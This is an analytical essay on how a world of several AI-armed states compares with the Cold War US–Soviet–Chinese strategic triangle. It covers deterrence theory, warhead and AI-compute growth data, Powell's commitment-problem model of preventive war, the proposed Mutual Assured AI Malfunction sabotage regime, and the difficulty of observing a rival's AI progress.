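# How a world of several AI-armed powers differs from the Cold War strategic triangle

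## The three-power Cold War case and what it takes for its lessons to carry over

From about 1969 to 1989, the United States, the Soviet Union and China formed what scholars call a strategic triangle, in which relations between any two powers depend on each one's relations with the third. All three had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union and China fought on their shared border, yet no nuclear war followed. This makes the triangle an obvious precedent for a world in which several rival states have advanced artificial intelligence. How useful the precedent is depends on why the three powers avoided nuclear war and whether the same reasons would apply again.

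### How the triangle formed and ended

China and the Soviet Union signed a thirty-year alliance in 1950, but it deteriorated within a decade as they quarrelled over ideology, status and nuclear weapons. *Japan, China and the American Pivot* (Dittmer, 2014) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broke a promise to supply China with nuclear weapons. Mao Zedong launched a crash programme for China to build its own. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and Soviet troops counterattacked thirteen days later. The two fights killed 30 Chinese and at least 91 Soviets, according to *Restoring Chaos to History* (Lüthi, 2012). Moscow then hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites.

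Beijing was frightened and had almost no friends, so it became willing to talk to Washington. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, went there secretly in July 1971, Nixon followed in February 1972, and the two countries opened full diplomatic relations in 1979. For most of the 1970s the United States got on better with each communist power than they did with each other. By 1983 relations between Washington and Moscow had badly worsened, Beijing and Moscow were talking again, and China had taken over the position the United States had held between the other two. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's visit to Beijing in May 1989 restored normal relations between China and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

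Lüthi's research in Chinese, American and former Eastern bloc records suggests that the three governments were improvising in 1969, the year the triangle took shape. None had a worked-out policy toward the other two, and they misread one another. In July, four Chinese marshals whom Mao had asked to study the country's position wrote what Lüthi identifies as the first official Chinese analysis to use the idea of a three-way power struggle. The marshals recommended that China go on opposing both superpowers.

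### What makes three powers a triangle

Dittmer's *The Strategic Triangle* (1981) argues that three strong states form a triangle only if they meet two preconditions. Each state must recognise all three as strategically important, and the relationship between any two must be open to influence from each one's relationship with the third. China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam illustrates the second precondition. The analyst Banning Garrett argued that the triangle explains Moscow's and Washington's responses to the invasion better than events in Indochina do, because each leadership remained wary of the third power while it dealt with the second.

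Dittmer described three patterns in 1981 and added a fourth, in which all three powers are hostile to one another, in his 2014 restatement. His labels come from romance. The dates below are approximate, and real relations were never simply "good" or "bad".

| Pattern in plain words | Dittmer's label | Nearest Cold War example |
|---|---|---|
| All three on good terms | Ménage à trois | Arguably a few weeks in the spring of 1989 |
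| Two partners against an outsider | Stable marriage | China and the Soviet Union against the United States, early 1950s |
| One power on good terms with two rivals | Romantic triangle | The United States in the early 1970s |
| All three hostile to one another | Unit veto | Most of the 1960s |

The pivot is the power on good terms with both rivals. Dittmer ranks this as the best position for a single state, although the three would do better collectively if all were friends. States therefore have a constant incentive to try to change the pattern of relations. In his account, they also try to preserve patterns they like through treaties or a shared ideology, and periodic crises then test whether the commitment was real. The Sino-Soviet alliance failed even though it had both a treaty and a shared ideology.

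Dittmer's model deliberately leaves out domestic politics. It does allow for unequal strength, at least in the 2014 version. There, good relations with a strong state are worth more than good relations with a weak one, and Dittmer thinks the strongest of the three is best qualified to be pivot if it can mediate between the other two. In the 1980s, people disagreed about whether the idea of a strategic triangle was useful to governments. In May 1983 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the American military, brought together thirty-five officials and foreign-policy specialists to discuss how to handle the triangle. Levin and Pollack (1984), in *Managing the Strategic Triangle*, reported that the participants disagreed about whether it existed. One camp wanted to drop the idea as a model for policy, chiefly because the three powers were so unequal. Another thought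 the triangle was inescapable because any dealings between two of the countries were bound to affect the third. A few people took a middle position and were willing to keep it as a metaphor.

Most participants agreed that the early 1970s, the triangle's best years from an American point of view, came from a coincidence unlikely to recur: an acute Soviet threat to China, a Chinese leadership recovering from the Cultural Revolution, and a Soviet government eager for an arms treaty with Washington. Michel Oksenberg, a China scholar who wrote one of the workshop's papers, added that each side had continually overestimated its leverage over the others, with the one clear exception of Sino-American dealings from 1970 to 1973.

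Some historians go further and argue that the Cold War remained a two-power contest throughout, with China as a complication. China's forces had little reach beyond its borders, its military technology lagged far behind, and its economy did not yet matter much to the world. The Wilson Center's *Tripolar Instability* (2023) also describes the Cold War nuclear order as bipolar and says a three-power order is emerging only now, as China's arsenal grows. By contrast, *The collapsing triangle* (1983) treats China as crucial to both superpowers' calculations, and suggests that worry about American policy in the Far East pushed Moscow toward better relations with the West.

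These positions can be reconciled because China figured heavily in the other two governments' thinking but could do rather little to them. The Cold War triangle therefore meets Dittmer's preconditions, but China was much weaker than the other two powers, which limits what we can learn from it. Any lessons about restraint between equals come almost entirely from the American-Soviet pair, while the evidence on how a weak nuclear power survives between two strong ones comes from China alone.

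### Deterrence, first strike and second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. In his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) called one of the most authoritative statements of American policy, President John F. Kennedy said that for nuclear deterrence to work, enough weapons must survive the enemy's attack, get through its defences and "inflict unacceptable loss".

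A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, complained in the late 1950s that people confused the two and judged safety by counting bombs. He argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a country needs "a capability to strike second" to deter an attack. By that standard, a thousand bombers parked on a few known airfields may deter less than a handful of submarines that nobody can find.

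A state can have such a capability in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal for China's place in the triangle. The superpowers aimed at assured destruction, the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. A small nuclear state usually cannot promise that, but it may still benefit from first-strike uncertainty, the attacker's doubt that it could destroy every weapon. Suppose a country has twenty missiles and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of destroying all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The attacker faces roughly seven chances in eight that at least one missile survives, which may be enough to deter it. This result depends heavily on independence, because an attacker that learned where all twenty were hidden would have much better odds of destroying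 them all.

When two rivals can each retaliate after being attacked, neither gains much by striking first, and neither has to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its arsenal on the ground. Both are under pressure to fire if neither could retaliate after an attack. New technology can push rivals toward this more dangerous situation. Dittmer noted in 1981 that more accurate missiles, each carrying several warheads, had led some Western observers to think Moscow was gaining the ability to launch a disabling first strike, and that Soviet observers might plausibly have concluded the same about Washington.

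### Several AI-armed powers: what exists and what is forecast

An AI power is a state whose military and economic strength depends largely on advanced AI that it controls. A world of several AI-armed powers would have at least three such states, each adjusting to what the others build and to how the others get along with one another.

A world of several AI-armed powers partly exists in late 2026. Companies in the United States and China build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, whether released or not. Both governments treat AI as a matter of national security, and both countries' armed forces are adopting it. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, as do Russia and several others, so any AI rivalry exists alongside the older nuclear one.

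The rest is forecast. No state's power yet rests mainly on AI; soldiers, factories and warheads still count for more. Companies own the leading systems, and the degree of government control varies by country and over time. No one has publicly demonstrated a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, although much of the strategic writing assumes that one is coming. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes one such proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The third AI power that a triangle requires is also a forecast, since the only candidates as of late 2026 are the United States and China.

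### When a lesson carries over

An argument from analogy has more steps than people usually say aloud. Take the claim that rival AI powers can agree to limits because Washington and Moscow did. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Cold War rivals agreed to limits on their nuclear missiles.
2. They could do so because each side was able to count the other's missiles from space.
3. Rival AI powers can count whatever matters in each other's AI, or have some substitute for counting.
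4. So rival AI powers can agree to limits as well.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Step 2 is harder to establish because it is a claim about causes, and the Cold War happened only once, so nobody can rerun it without the satellites. Lüthi's picture of 1969 adds to the difficulty, because governments that blunder into a good result offer little guidance on how to repeat it. Step 3 is about the present and the future, and it is easier to satisfy than it looks, because the old condition need not hold in its old form if something else serves the same purpose.

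If step 3 fails, the Cold War is no longer a reason for confidence in the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. AI powers might reach agreements by a route the Cold War powers never tried.

Most of what people want to borrow from the triangle leans on one or more of five conditions:

- Slow change. Missiles and submarines took years to build, so a government that fell behind had time to notice and respond.
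- Countable strength. Silos, bombers and submarines were large physical objects, and a rival could form a fair idea of how many there were.
- Deterrence with few weapons. A small arsenal could make a much stronger enemy hesitate, which is how China could sit at the table at all.
- Clear attribution. A government under attack could establish who had done it with enough confidence to act, and the threat to retaliate depended on that.
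- Stable membership. The same three players stayed in the game for two decades. All of them were states, and each had time to learn how the others behaved.

None of these conditions held perfectly even during the Cold War, which complicates the test. Where a condition was weak and peace survived anyway, the peace may never have depended on it, in which case its absence from the AI case is less alarming. Or the three powers may have been lucky, in which case there was never a lesson to transfer. Only the details of each case can help decide which explanation is right.

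Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and found that much of the value their authors got from the comparison did not depend on the two technologies being alike. The differences they list are large. AI is software, it progresses very fast, private companies lead it whereas governments led early nuclear work, outsiders struggle to verify what anyone has built, and there is no common view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. But nuclear strategy still gave these authors a precise vocabulary. Its bold early proposals, such as international control of all dangerous atomic work, made similar ideas for AI easier to discuss, and its failures served as warnings.

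Differences between AI and nuclear technology can also be instructive. Several of the works discuss whether governments could control AI by controlling advanced computer chips, much as they control uranium. The comparison helps up to a point, because chips are physical and few firms can make the best ones. But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. And once someone releases a trained model's parameters, others can run the model without having built it, which has no direct equivalent in nuclear technology. These two differences show people designing chip controls which problems to work on.

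Hatz's favourable verdict deserves somewhat less weight for two reasons. She included only works that engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so writers who think the comparison is a waste of time had little chance of being included. Her sample also deals mostly with the Manhattan Project, American-Soviet rivalry and international nuclear bodies, and hardly covers the three-power triangle.

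## How fast the balance of power shifts

People who say that AI moves faster than nuclear arsenals did may mean that everyone's capability is growing faster, or that one power is gaining on the others faster. A government is threatened by a change in its share of total capability, and three rivals that each double their strength every year keep the same shares. AI capability has so far grown enormously with very little change in shares, whereas during the Cold War overall growth was modest and shares changed a lot.

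### Warheads from 1965 to 1985

The stockpile figures below are rounded estimates from the Nuclear Notebook, a column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A doubling time is how long a stockpile would take to double at its growth rate over the previous five years. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 6,100 warheads in 1965 to 11,600 in 1970, so its doubling time was 5 × ln 2 ÷ ln(11,600 ÷ 6,100), or 5.4 years.

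| Year | United States | Soviet Union | China | American share of the three | Soviet doubling time | Chinese doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 | 5 | 84% | – | – |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 | 75 | 69% | 5.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,100 | 180 | 59% | 7.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,100 | 205 | 44% | 7.6 years | 27 years |
| 1985 | 23,400 | 39,200 | 243 | 37% | 13 years | 20 years |

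The Soviet and Chinese figures are less certain than they look. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, complain that China still refuses to provide basic information about its arsenal. Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) describes the number of Soviet non-strategic weapons, meant for the battlefield or for regional targets, as very uncertain. But even fairly large errors would not change the broad pattern.

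The three stockpiles combined grew slowly, from about 37,000 warheads to about 63,000 in twenty years. Over the same period the American share fell by more than half, partly because the United States cut its own stockpile by a quarter. China's stockpile grew from five bombs in 1965 to 75 in 1970, by far the fastest growth in the table, but this raised its share to only a fifth of one percent.

When a country's share of warheads falls, its chance of winning a war may not fall with it. By the late 1960s each superpower could expect to retaliate after a first strike, so the Soviet Union's next ten thousand warheads added much less to its power than its first thousand had. When the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in the late 1970s, very little changed as a result.

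### How fast AI grows, and who gets the growth

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

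The total AI computing power in existence is a closer counterpart to a warhead stockpile than new sales are, because sales count only what is added. That total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Even at its fastest in the table, the Soviet stockpile took more than nine times as long to double.

The chips are also doing more useful work. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) also estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can get the same result a year later with about a sixth of the computation. Multiplying this efficiency gain by the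 growth in chips gives something like twentyfold a year, although nobody knows how much of that turns into useful ability.

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough measure of AI ability by counting how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. A doubling time makes little sense for a score that cannot pass 100, but nothing in the nuclear record from 1969 to 1989 changed this much in thirteen months.

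Growth in AI computing power has so far done little to close the gap between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, puts the American share of new capacity in the first half of 2026 higher, at 78 percent. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but it relies more on weaker ones, and American export controls limit what it can buy. Epoch works mainly from customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so its figures could miss some chips that China makes at home.

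With a gap that size, even a faster-growing challenger takes a long time to catch up. If Chinese computing power grew fourfold a year and American computing power 3.3-fold, China would still need about ten years to draw level. Meanwhile, the lead among companies has changed hands repeatedly. Since August 2024 the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI lists sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among those that have held the record. All of these sites are in the United States, so the American position has hardly changed.

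Fast growth does make it more damaging to stop building while others continue. If the Soviet Union had stopped building warheads for a year in the late 1960s, it would have ended the year with about 12 percent fewer than planned. A country that stopped adding AI computing power for a year would end up with about 70 percent less than if it had continued. If American companies paused for a year while everyone else kept growing 3.3-fold, the American share would drop from 72 percent to about 44 percent, a bigger fall than in the American share of warheads between 1965 and 1975. A blockade of Taiwan or a successful sabotage campaign could therefore shift the balance as much in months as steady Soviet production did in a decade.

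Negotiators also have trouble keeping up. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to negotiate their first agreement limiting strategic missiles. The Soviet stockpile grew by roughly 30 percent in that time. At present rates, the world's AI computing power would grow about twentyfold during a negotiation of the same length, leaving any numerical ceiling proposed at the start badly out of date by the end.

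### Why a fast shift can cause a war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree about who would win should both prefer a settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The promise may be sincere, but nothing will hold the state to it once it is stronger, and the declining state can foresee this. Even a government with no wish to expand may then prefer a preventive attack, which uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

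How large and how fast does the shift have to be? Robert Powell worked this out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), and a simplified version needs only a few symbols. Two states divide a stream of benefits, such as territory and influence, and the whole stream is worth 1. Today's benefits are worth 1 − δ and everything from tomorrow on is worth δ, so a δ close to 1 means that today is a small part of the whole. A war settles the matter for good and the winner takes everything. The declining state wins with probability p if it fights today and p′ if it fights tomorrow. War costs the declining state c and its rival k. Then:

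1. Fighting today gives the declining state p − c.
2. Tomorrow the rising state can get 1 − p′ − k by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the declining state with p′ + k at most.
3. The best the declining state can do by keeping the peace is to take all of today's benefits and then that maximum, for a total of (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + k).
4. It prefers war today if p − c is larger than this total. Rearranged, the condition is p − δp′ > (1 − δ) + c + δk.

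The result agrees with Powell's more general condition, which says that peace breaks down when the amount the rising state can secure by fighting grows, after discounting, by more than the two sides save by avoiding war. Here that amount goes from 1 − p − k to 1 − p′ − k, and the saving is c + k. The condition is therefore δ(1 − p′ − k) − (1 − p − k) > c + k, which rearranges to the inequality in step 4.

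With δ = 0.9 and c = k = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.29. If the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.095 and peace holds. If its chance is about to fall to 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.32 and the state attacks. The threshold is a fall to about 0.23.

In the second case, the rising state cannot concede enough in time. War today is worth 0.4 to the declining state. Once that value collapses to 0.2, the declining state can hope for at most 0.3 from tomorrow on, which is worth 0.27 today. It therefore needs another 0.13 now to make peace worthwhile, but all of today's benefits together are worth only 0.1. The rising state would willingly make up the difference from its future gains, but nobody can hold it to that promise.

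Small shifts are different because concessions can cover them. If the declining state slips from 0.5 to 0.45, it needs 0.085 today even if its rival drives the hardest possible bargain tomorrow, and today's 0.1 is enough. If the whole fall from 0.5 to 0.2 happens in six steps of 0.05, the left-hand side never rises above 0.095. The rising state can therefore keep the peace at each step by letting its rival keep, for the moment, a little more than its strength would justify. The declining state ends up just as weak as it would after a collapse, but it never has a good reason to fight along the way.

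The time a shift takes also matters, because it changes δ. If a shift takes a month instead of a year, the rising state has only a month's worth of benefits to hand over today. Suppose a state's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.275, just under the threshold, and peace holds. With δ = 0.99, roughly the monthly equivalent of the same patience, the left-hand side is about 0.25 but the threshold drops to about 0.21, so the same loss of strength leads to war.

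In the model, both governments know p and p′ exactly, but real governments can badly misjudge a rival's progress. Nuclear weapons would also make c and k far larger than 0.1. War is the model's only alternative to a bargain, but a government could instead sabotage a rival's data centres. Sabotage would cost less than a war, which makes acting early more tempting, but it would also achieve less, since the rival can rebuild.

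### The sudden shifts of the nuclear age

The balance of power sometimes shifted suddenly during the Cold War too. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953. Some Americans in and around the government wanted to attack before the Soviet arsenal could grow, but the Truman administration rejected the idea in 1950. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later, in June 1967. American officials considered attacking the Chinese programme before the first test, and Moscow hinted in 1969 that it might attack the programme.

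In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, and the ratio was clearly going to get worse for Washington. On the numbers alone, this was a strong case for preventive attack. The United States did not attack, partly because a few hundred early atomic bombs might not have defeated the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have marched into western Europe.

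The 1949 test also changed expectations much faster than it changed what Moscow could do. The Soviet Union still had to build more bombs and the aircraft and missiles to carry them to America, which took most of the 1950s. In the model's terms, a sudden breakthrough turned into a series of fairly small steps. The condition of slow change therefore held only in part, because technology sometimes jumped. The slowness came mostly from building forces. If that delay kept the shifts manageable, the question for AI is how long a lead in the laboratory takes to become a lead in usable force.

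### Automated research as a source of sudden leads

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the balance of power could shift very quickly. The paper defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the scheme of deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, against the objection that no country could get far enough ahead to dominate because China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a gap that small is dangerous once AI does AI research without human help (an "intelligence recursion"). Each generation of AI would design a better one at machine speed, and a small head start could become an enormous one. The leading country could then use superhuman AI scientists to develop new weapons and field breakthroughs faster than anyone else. In their worst case, it could undermine nuclear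 deterrence altogether.

The companies building frontier AI are planning for it to speed up research dramatically. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. This worries people because a country that sped up its research tenfold six months before its rival would complete five years' worth of research at the old pace before the rival's speed-up began. That calculation assumes that a shortage of researchers is what limits progress. But experiments also need chips, whose supply doubles only about every seven months, so a workforce that thinks ten times faster may spend much of its time waiting for computers.

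Automated research no longer looks remote. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecast covers only when such AI will exist, and if several companies in two countries reach that point close together, nobody will necessarily end up far ahead.

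The whole argument depends on how long the recursion would last. One critic, David Abecassis, has argued that it could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. But it would also leave time for bargaining. A slower recursion would make the shift in power more like the series of small steps that concessions can offset, and would reduce the need to threaten an attack.

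### Mazarr's case for gradual change

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" rather than in a single moment, probably over a longer period than some advocates have suggested. He also expects it to be uneven, with AI far ahead of humans in some fields and much less useful in others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are so complicated and so subject to chance that more intelligence won't produce proportionate results. Even where AI helps a great deal, scientists still have to validate discoveries and factories still have to make products, which he thinks will often take years.

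If he is right, no single step is large enough to satisfy the inequality. He therefore wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to focus on withstanding attacks and accidents. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when stability rested on second strikes, because it would have both sides constantly threatening to strike early.

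Mazarr's claim about the pace of AI progress has held up less well than his claim about what happens afterwards. The Remote Labor Index result seems more than a small step, and the AI Futures Project has had to bring its dates forward. But a model that can do two-fifths of a set of freelance projects does not give a country the means to sink submarines. A missile defence good enough to stop a nuclear attack would still require building and testing interceptors, which a rival might notice. Hendrycks and Khoja give reasons to think AI would shorten this process but little evidence about how much. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) offers only a preliminary assessment, because researchers have barely begun to work out how AI will change fighting.

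Cyberattack is the clearest exception to the delay. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Such a capability can be used without manufacturing anything first. A sudden lead in AI would therefore probably show up first in cyber operations, which could do serious damage but could not be relied on to disarm a nuclear power. On present evidence, a sudden lead in AI capability is quite possible, but an equally sudden collapse in a rival's chance of winning a war is much less likely.

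### What leaders believe, and what a third power adds

Governments act on the future they expect, so a false belief in a coming collapse could be as dangerous as a real one. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that would make a preventive attack more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, their work implies that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so explaining to leaders how much AI might change the world could itself raise the risk. Mazarr finds little sign of this fear so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, he writes, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

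RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game and reaches a bleaker conclusion. It starts with a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. The model then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come with an AI breakthrough. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which makes cooperation easier in many such games. The result depends on the chosen payoffs, though, and a version with Mazarr's slow and uneven gains could come out differently.

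Powell's model and RAND's game also have only two players. A third power could make war less attractive, because two rivals that fight each other both lose ground to whoever stays out. The Cold War powers did weigh this risk. But the third power may also be the one in decline. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The balance between the United States and China could stay steady while Russia's prospects against both collapsed, and Russia, unlike China in 1969, has thousands of nuclear warheads.

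## Measuring a rival's strength

Fear of a sudden shift in power depends on what each government can see of the others. During the Cold War, the superpowers became good at counting each other's missile launchers but stayed rather bad at counting warheads. Outsiders can count a rival's AI chips and data centres, but these are a poor guide to what its best models can do.

### Counting launchers from space

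By the early 1970s, American and Soviet satellites could photograph most of the equipment that would carry the other side's nuclear weapons over long distances. Missile silos took a long time to dig and could not be moved, and bombers stood on known airfields. A rival could not find submarines on patrol, but it could count them because satellites could watch the shipyards that built them and the ports they returned to. This helped stability, because each side knew roughly how many submarines it faced but could not use that knowledge to destroy them.

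The arms agreements of May 1972 relied on these satellites. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. According to the State Department's summary in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, each country would check the other's compliance by "national technical means of verification", meaning its own satellites and sensors. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. There were no inspectors on the ground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

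The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile launchers and had agreed to limit them, but a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. The United States was already fitting several warheads to some of its missiles at the time of the agreement, and the Soviet Union followed. The number of launchers soon became a much worse measure of striking power.

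### How wrong the estimates could be

Before reconnaissance satellites, American estimates of Soviet missiles were badly wrong. In August 1957 Moscow announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first Sputnik. In February 1959 Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history that Parkinson and Potter wrote for the agency. Their figures below compare what American intelligence projected in February 1960 with what later analysis found.

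| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' joint projection | Air Force's own projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had some evidence that the Soviet programme was slower than they had feared. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959, but by late August the Soviets had made only 15, so the agencies stopped calling it a crash programme. Because the tests continued, they still assumed that Moscow would deploy the missile in large numbers. They based their low estimate on the likely output of one factory and their high estimate on that of two. In fact, Moscow had decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. When the head of the CIA's missile branch briefed his director in February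 1960, nobody had yet identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites.

Papers published by the State Department show that estimates for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" Soviet launchers to 125. Photographs, intercepted communications and spies then supplied the missing evidence. The new estimate of September 1961, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. This was still too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 was right. The Air Force dissented and expected about 250.

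Analysts could forecast Soviet strength nearly two years ahead because they had found launch sites under construction and knew roughly how long one took to finish. Even the fastest schedule they considered took about eighteen months. Cold War powers could count each other's strength partly because it took so long to build. If the Soviet Union had been able to prepare a site in a month, Washington could have learned little from the same photographs about Soviet strength in 1963.

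China's arsenal remained hard to count for much longer. *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie, 2006) describes a 1984 paper in which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated China's stockpile at 360 warheads in one passage and 150 to 160 in another, and forecast 818 by 1994. In a handbook later that year, the agency estimated 225 to 300. It had no direct evidence of the stockpile's size, so it inferred it from nuclear tests and from the missiles and aircraft that might carry warheads.

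Independent researchers overestimated China's arsenal too. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen's yearly table of world stockpiles, reproduced in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, gives China 400 warheads in 2005 and 200 in 2006. The figure fell because the researchers had new information, not because China had dismantled half its arsenal. Johnston's *Nuclear Stockpiles* traces the 2006 figures to that year's July/August issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Federation of American Scientists, where Kristensen worked, also announced that China's stockpile appeared to be half as big as previously thought. The older table lists 425 Chinese warheads for 1985, while the newer series lists 243.

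Estimates could also be too low. Kristensen and Norris reported in 2013 that Britain's stockpile had peaked at about 500 warheads in the 1970s, compared with 350 in the older table. Researchers had missed nearly a third of the arsenal of a fairly open democracy, so they should be modest about their figures for secretive governments. China was deliberately secretive because, as Kristensen and colleagues explain, it believed that an adversary would be more cautious if it did not know what it faced. But an uncertain adversary may also assume the worst.

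After 1961, the two superpowers could count some of each other's forces, mostly launchers. Nobody outside China had a good count of its arsenal, but this did not lead to nuclear war. Good counts mattered more for arms control. Washington and Moscow could write a treaty limiting what they could count by satellite, while China accepted no limits on its arsenal, although its weakness gave it other reasons to refuse.

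### Why AI capability is harder to read

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four obstacles to watching a rival's AI progress. Arnold is criticizing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which can work only if governments notice a rival's bid for dominance in time to sabotage it.

1. Chips, computing power and data centres are visible but unreliable signs of progress. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much.
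2. Progress may come in bursts, too quickly for an intelligence service to detect and confirm a breakthrough.
3. Many companies develop AI at many sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
4. Close observation requires spying, which can provoke a crisis. A spy who can monitor a rival's project can also steal from it.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on it than American companies spent on their frontier models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. Someone who judged China's strength only by counting its advanced chips would not have expected it either.

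DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence that a government could miss a rival's decisive lead, because it came close to the best American models without passing them. DeepSeek also published the model, so others could test it from the day of release, whereas a government hiding a breakthrough would not announce it.

A large supply of chips can also lead analysts to overestimate a rival. Analysts in 1960 overestimated the Soviet missile force because they inferred the number of deployed missiles from what factories could produce. A data centre likewise shows only what its owner could do, since it looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Under the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, governments would distinguish dangerous AI projects from ordinary services before attacking. Arnold doubts that Washington or Beijing would do this both accurately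 and in time.

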